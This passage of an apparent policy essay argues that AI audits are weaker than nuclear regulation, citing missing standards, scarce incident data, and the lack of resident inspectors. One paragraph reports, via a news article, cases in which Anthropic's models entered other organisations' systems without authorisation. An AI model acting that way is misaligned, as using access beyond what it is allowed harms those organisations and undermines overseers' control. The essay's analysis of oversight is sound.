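Even a well-drafted independence rule would work less well for AI than for a bank or a laboratory, because auditors in those industries can rely on existing standards. A laboratory inspector can compare a reported dose with the approved study plan and the weighing records. Illinois wants AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but accepted standards for collecting evidence don't specify how many attempts a capability test needs or how strong a safeguard should be. Two competent auditors could follow them and still disagree about whether a model is safe to release. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. This is useful, but a committee of developers will be tempted to adopt their current practices as the standard.

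The AI industry also has little data on failures. US nuclear operators must report significant events within 60 days, and the NRC publishes the reports, so a cracked nozzle at one plant can prompt inspections at similar ones. Such reports led the NRC to ask Davis-Besse about its nozzles. AI developers have only recently begun to disclose comparable incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports four cases in which Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and mentions testing incidents at Meta and OpenAI. These disclosures help auditors decide where to look, but nobody knows how many similar incidents went unnoticed.

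A short record without disasters is weak evidence of safety. If a developer had launched 20 models without a disaster, the chance of disaster per launch could still be as high as 14%, since a company running that risk would get through 20 launches without one about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Models also change so quickly that an auditor may learn almost nothing about the latest model from the first of the 20. Auditors therefore need data on smaller failures, such as unread alerts and badly isolated tests, which happen often enough to measure.

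Third, AI developers have no resident inspectors. The NRC bases its own staff at every operating nuclear plant and limits how long each may stay at one site. Operators must give them immediate access, and employees may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. No government has a comparable right at an AI developer. Embedded evaluators may see nearly as much, but they enter by invitation, which the company can withdraw.

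Resident inspectors were not enough at Davis-Besse, so an AI regulator would need more than staff on site. Its inspectors would have to understand the models well enough to interpret what they saw, and AI companies would compete to hire the same people at several times a government salary. The inspectors would also need superiors who were willing to delay a launch on their evidence. In 2001, for example, the NRC's staff had a shutdown order ready for Davis-Besse, but the agency decided not to issue it.
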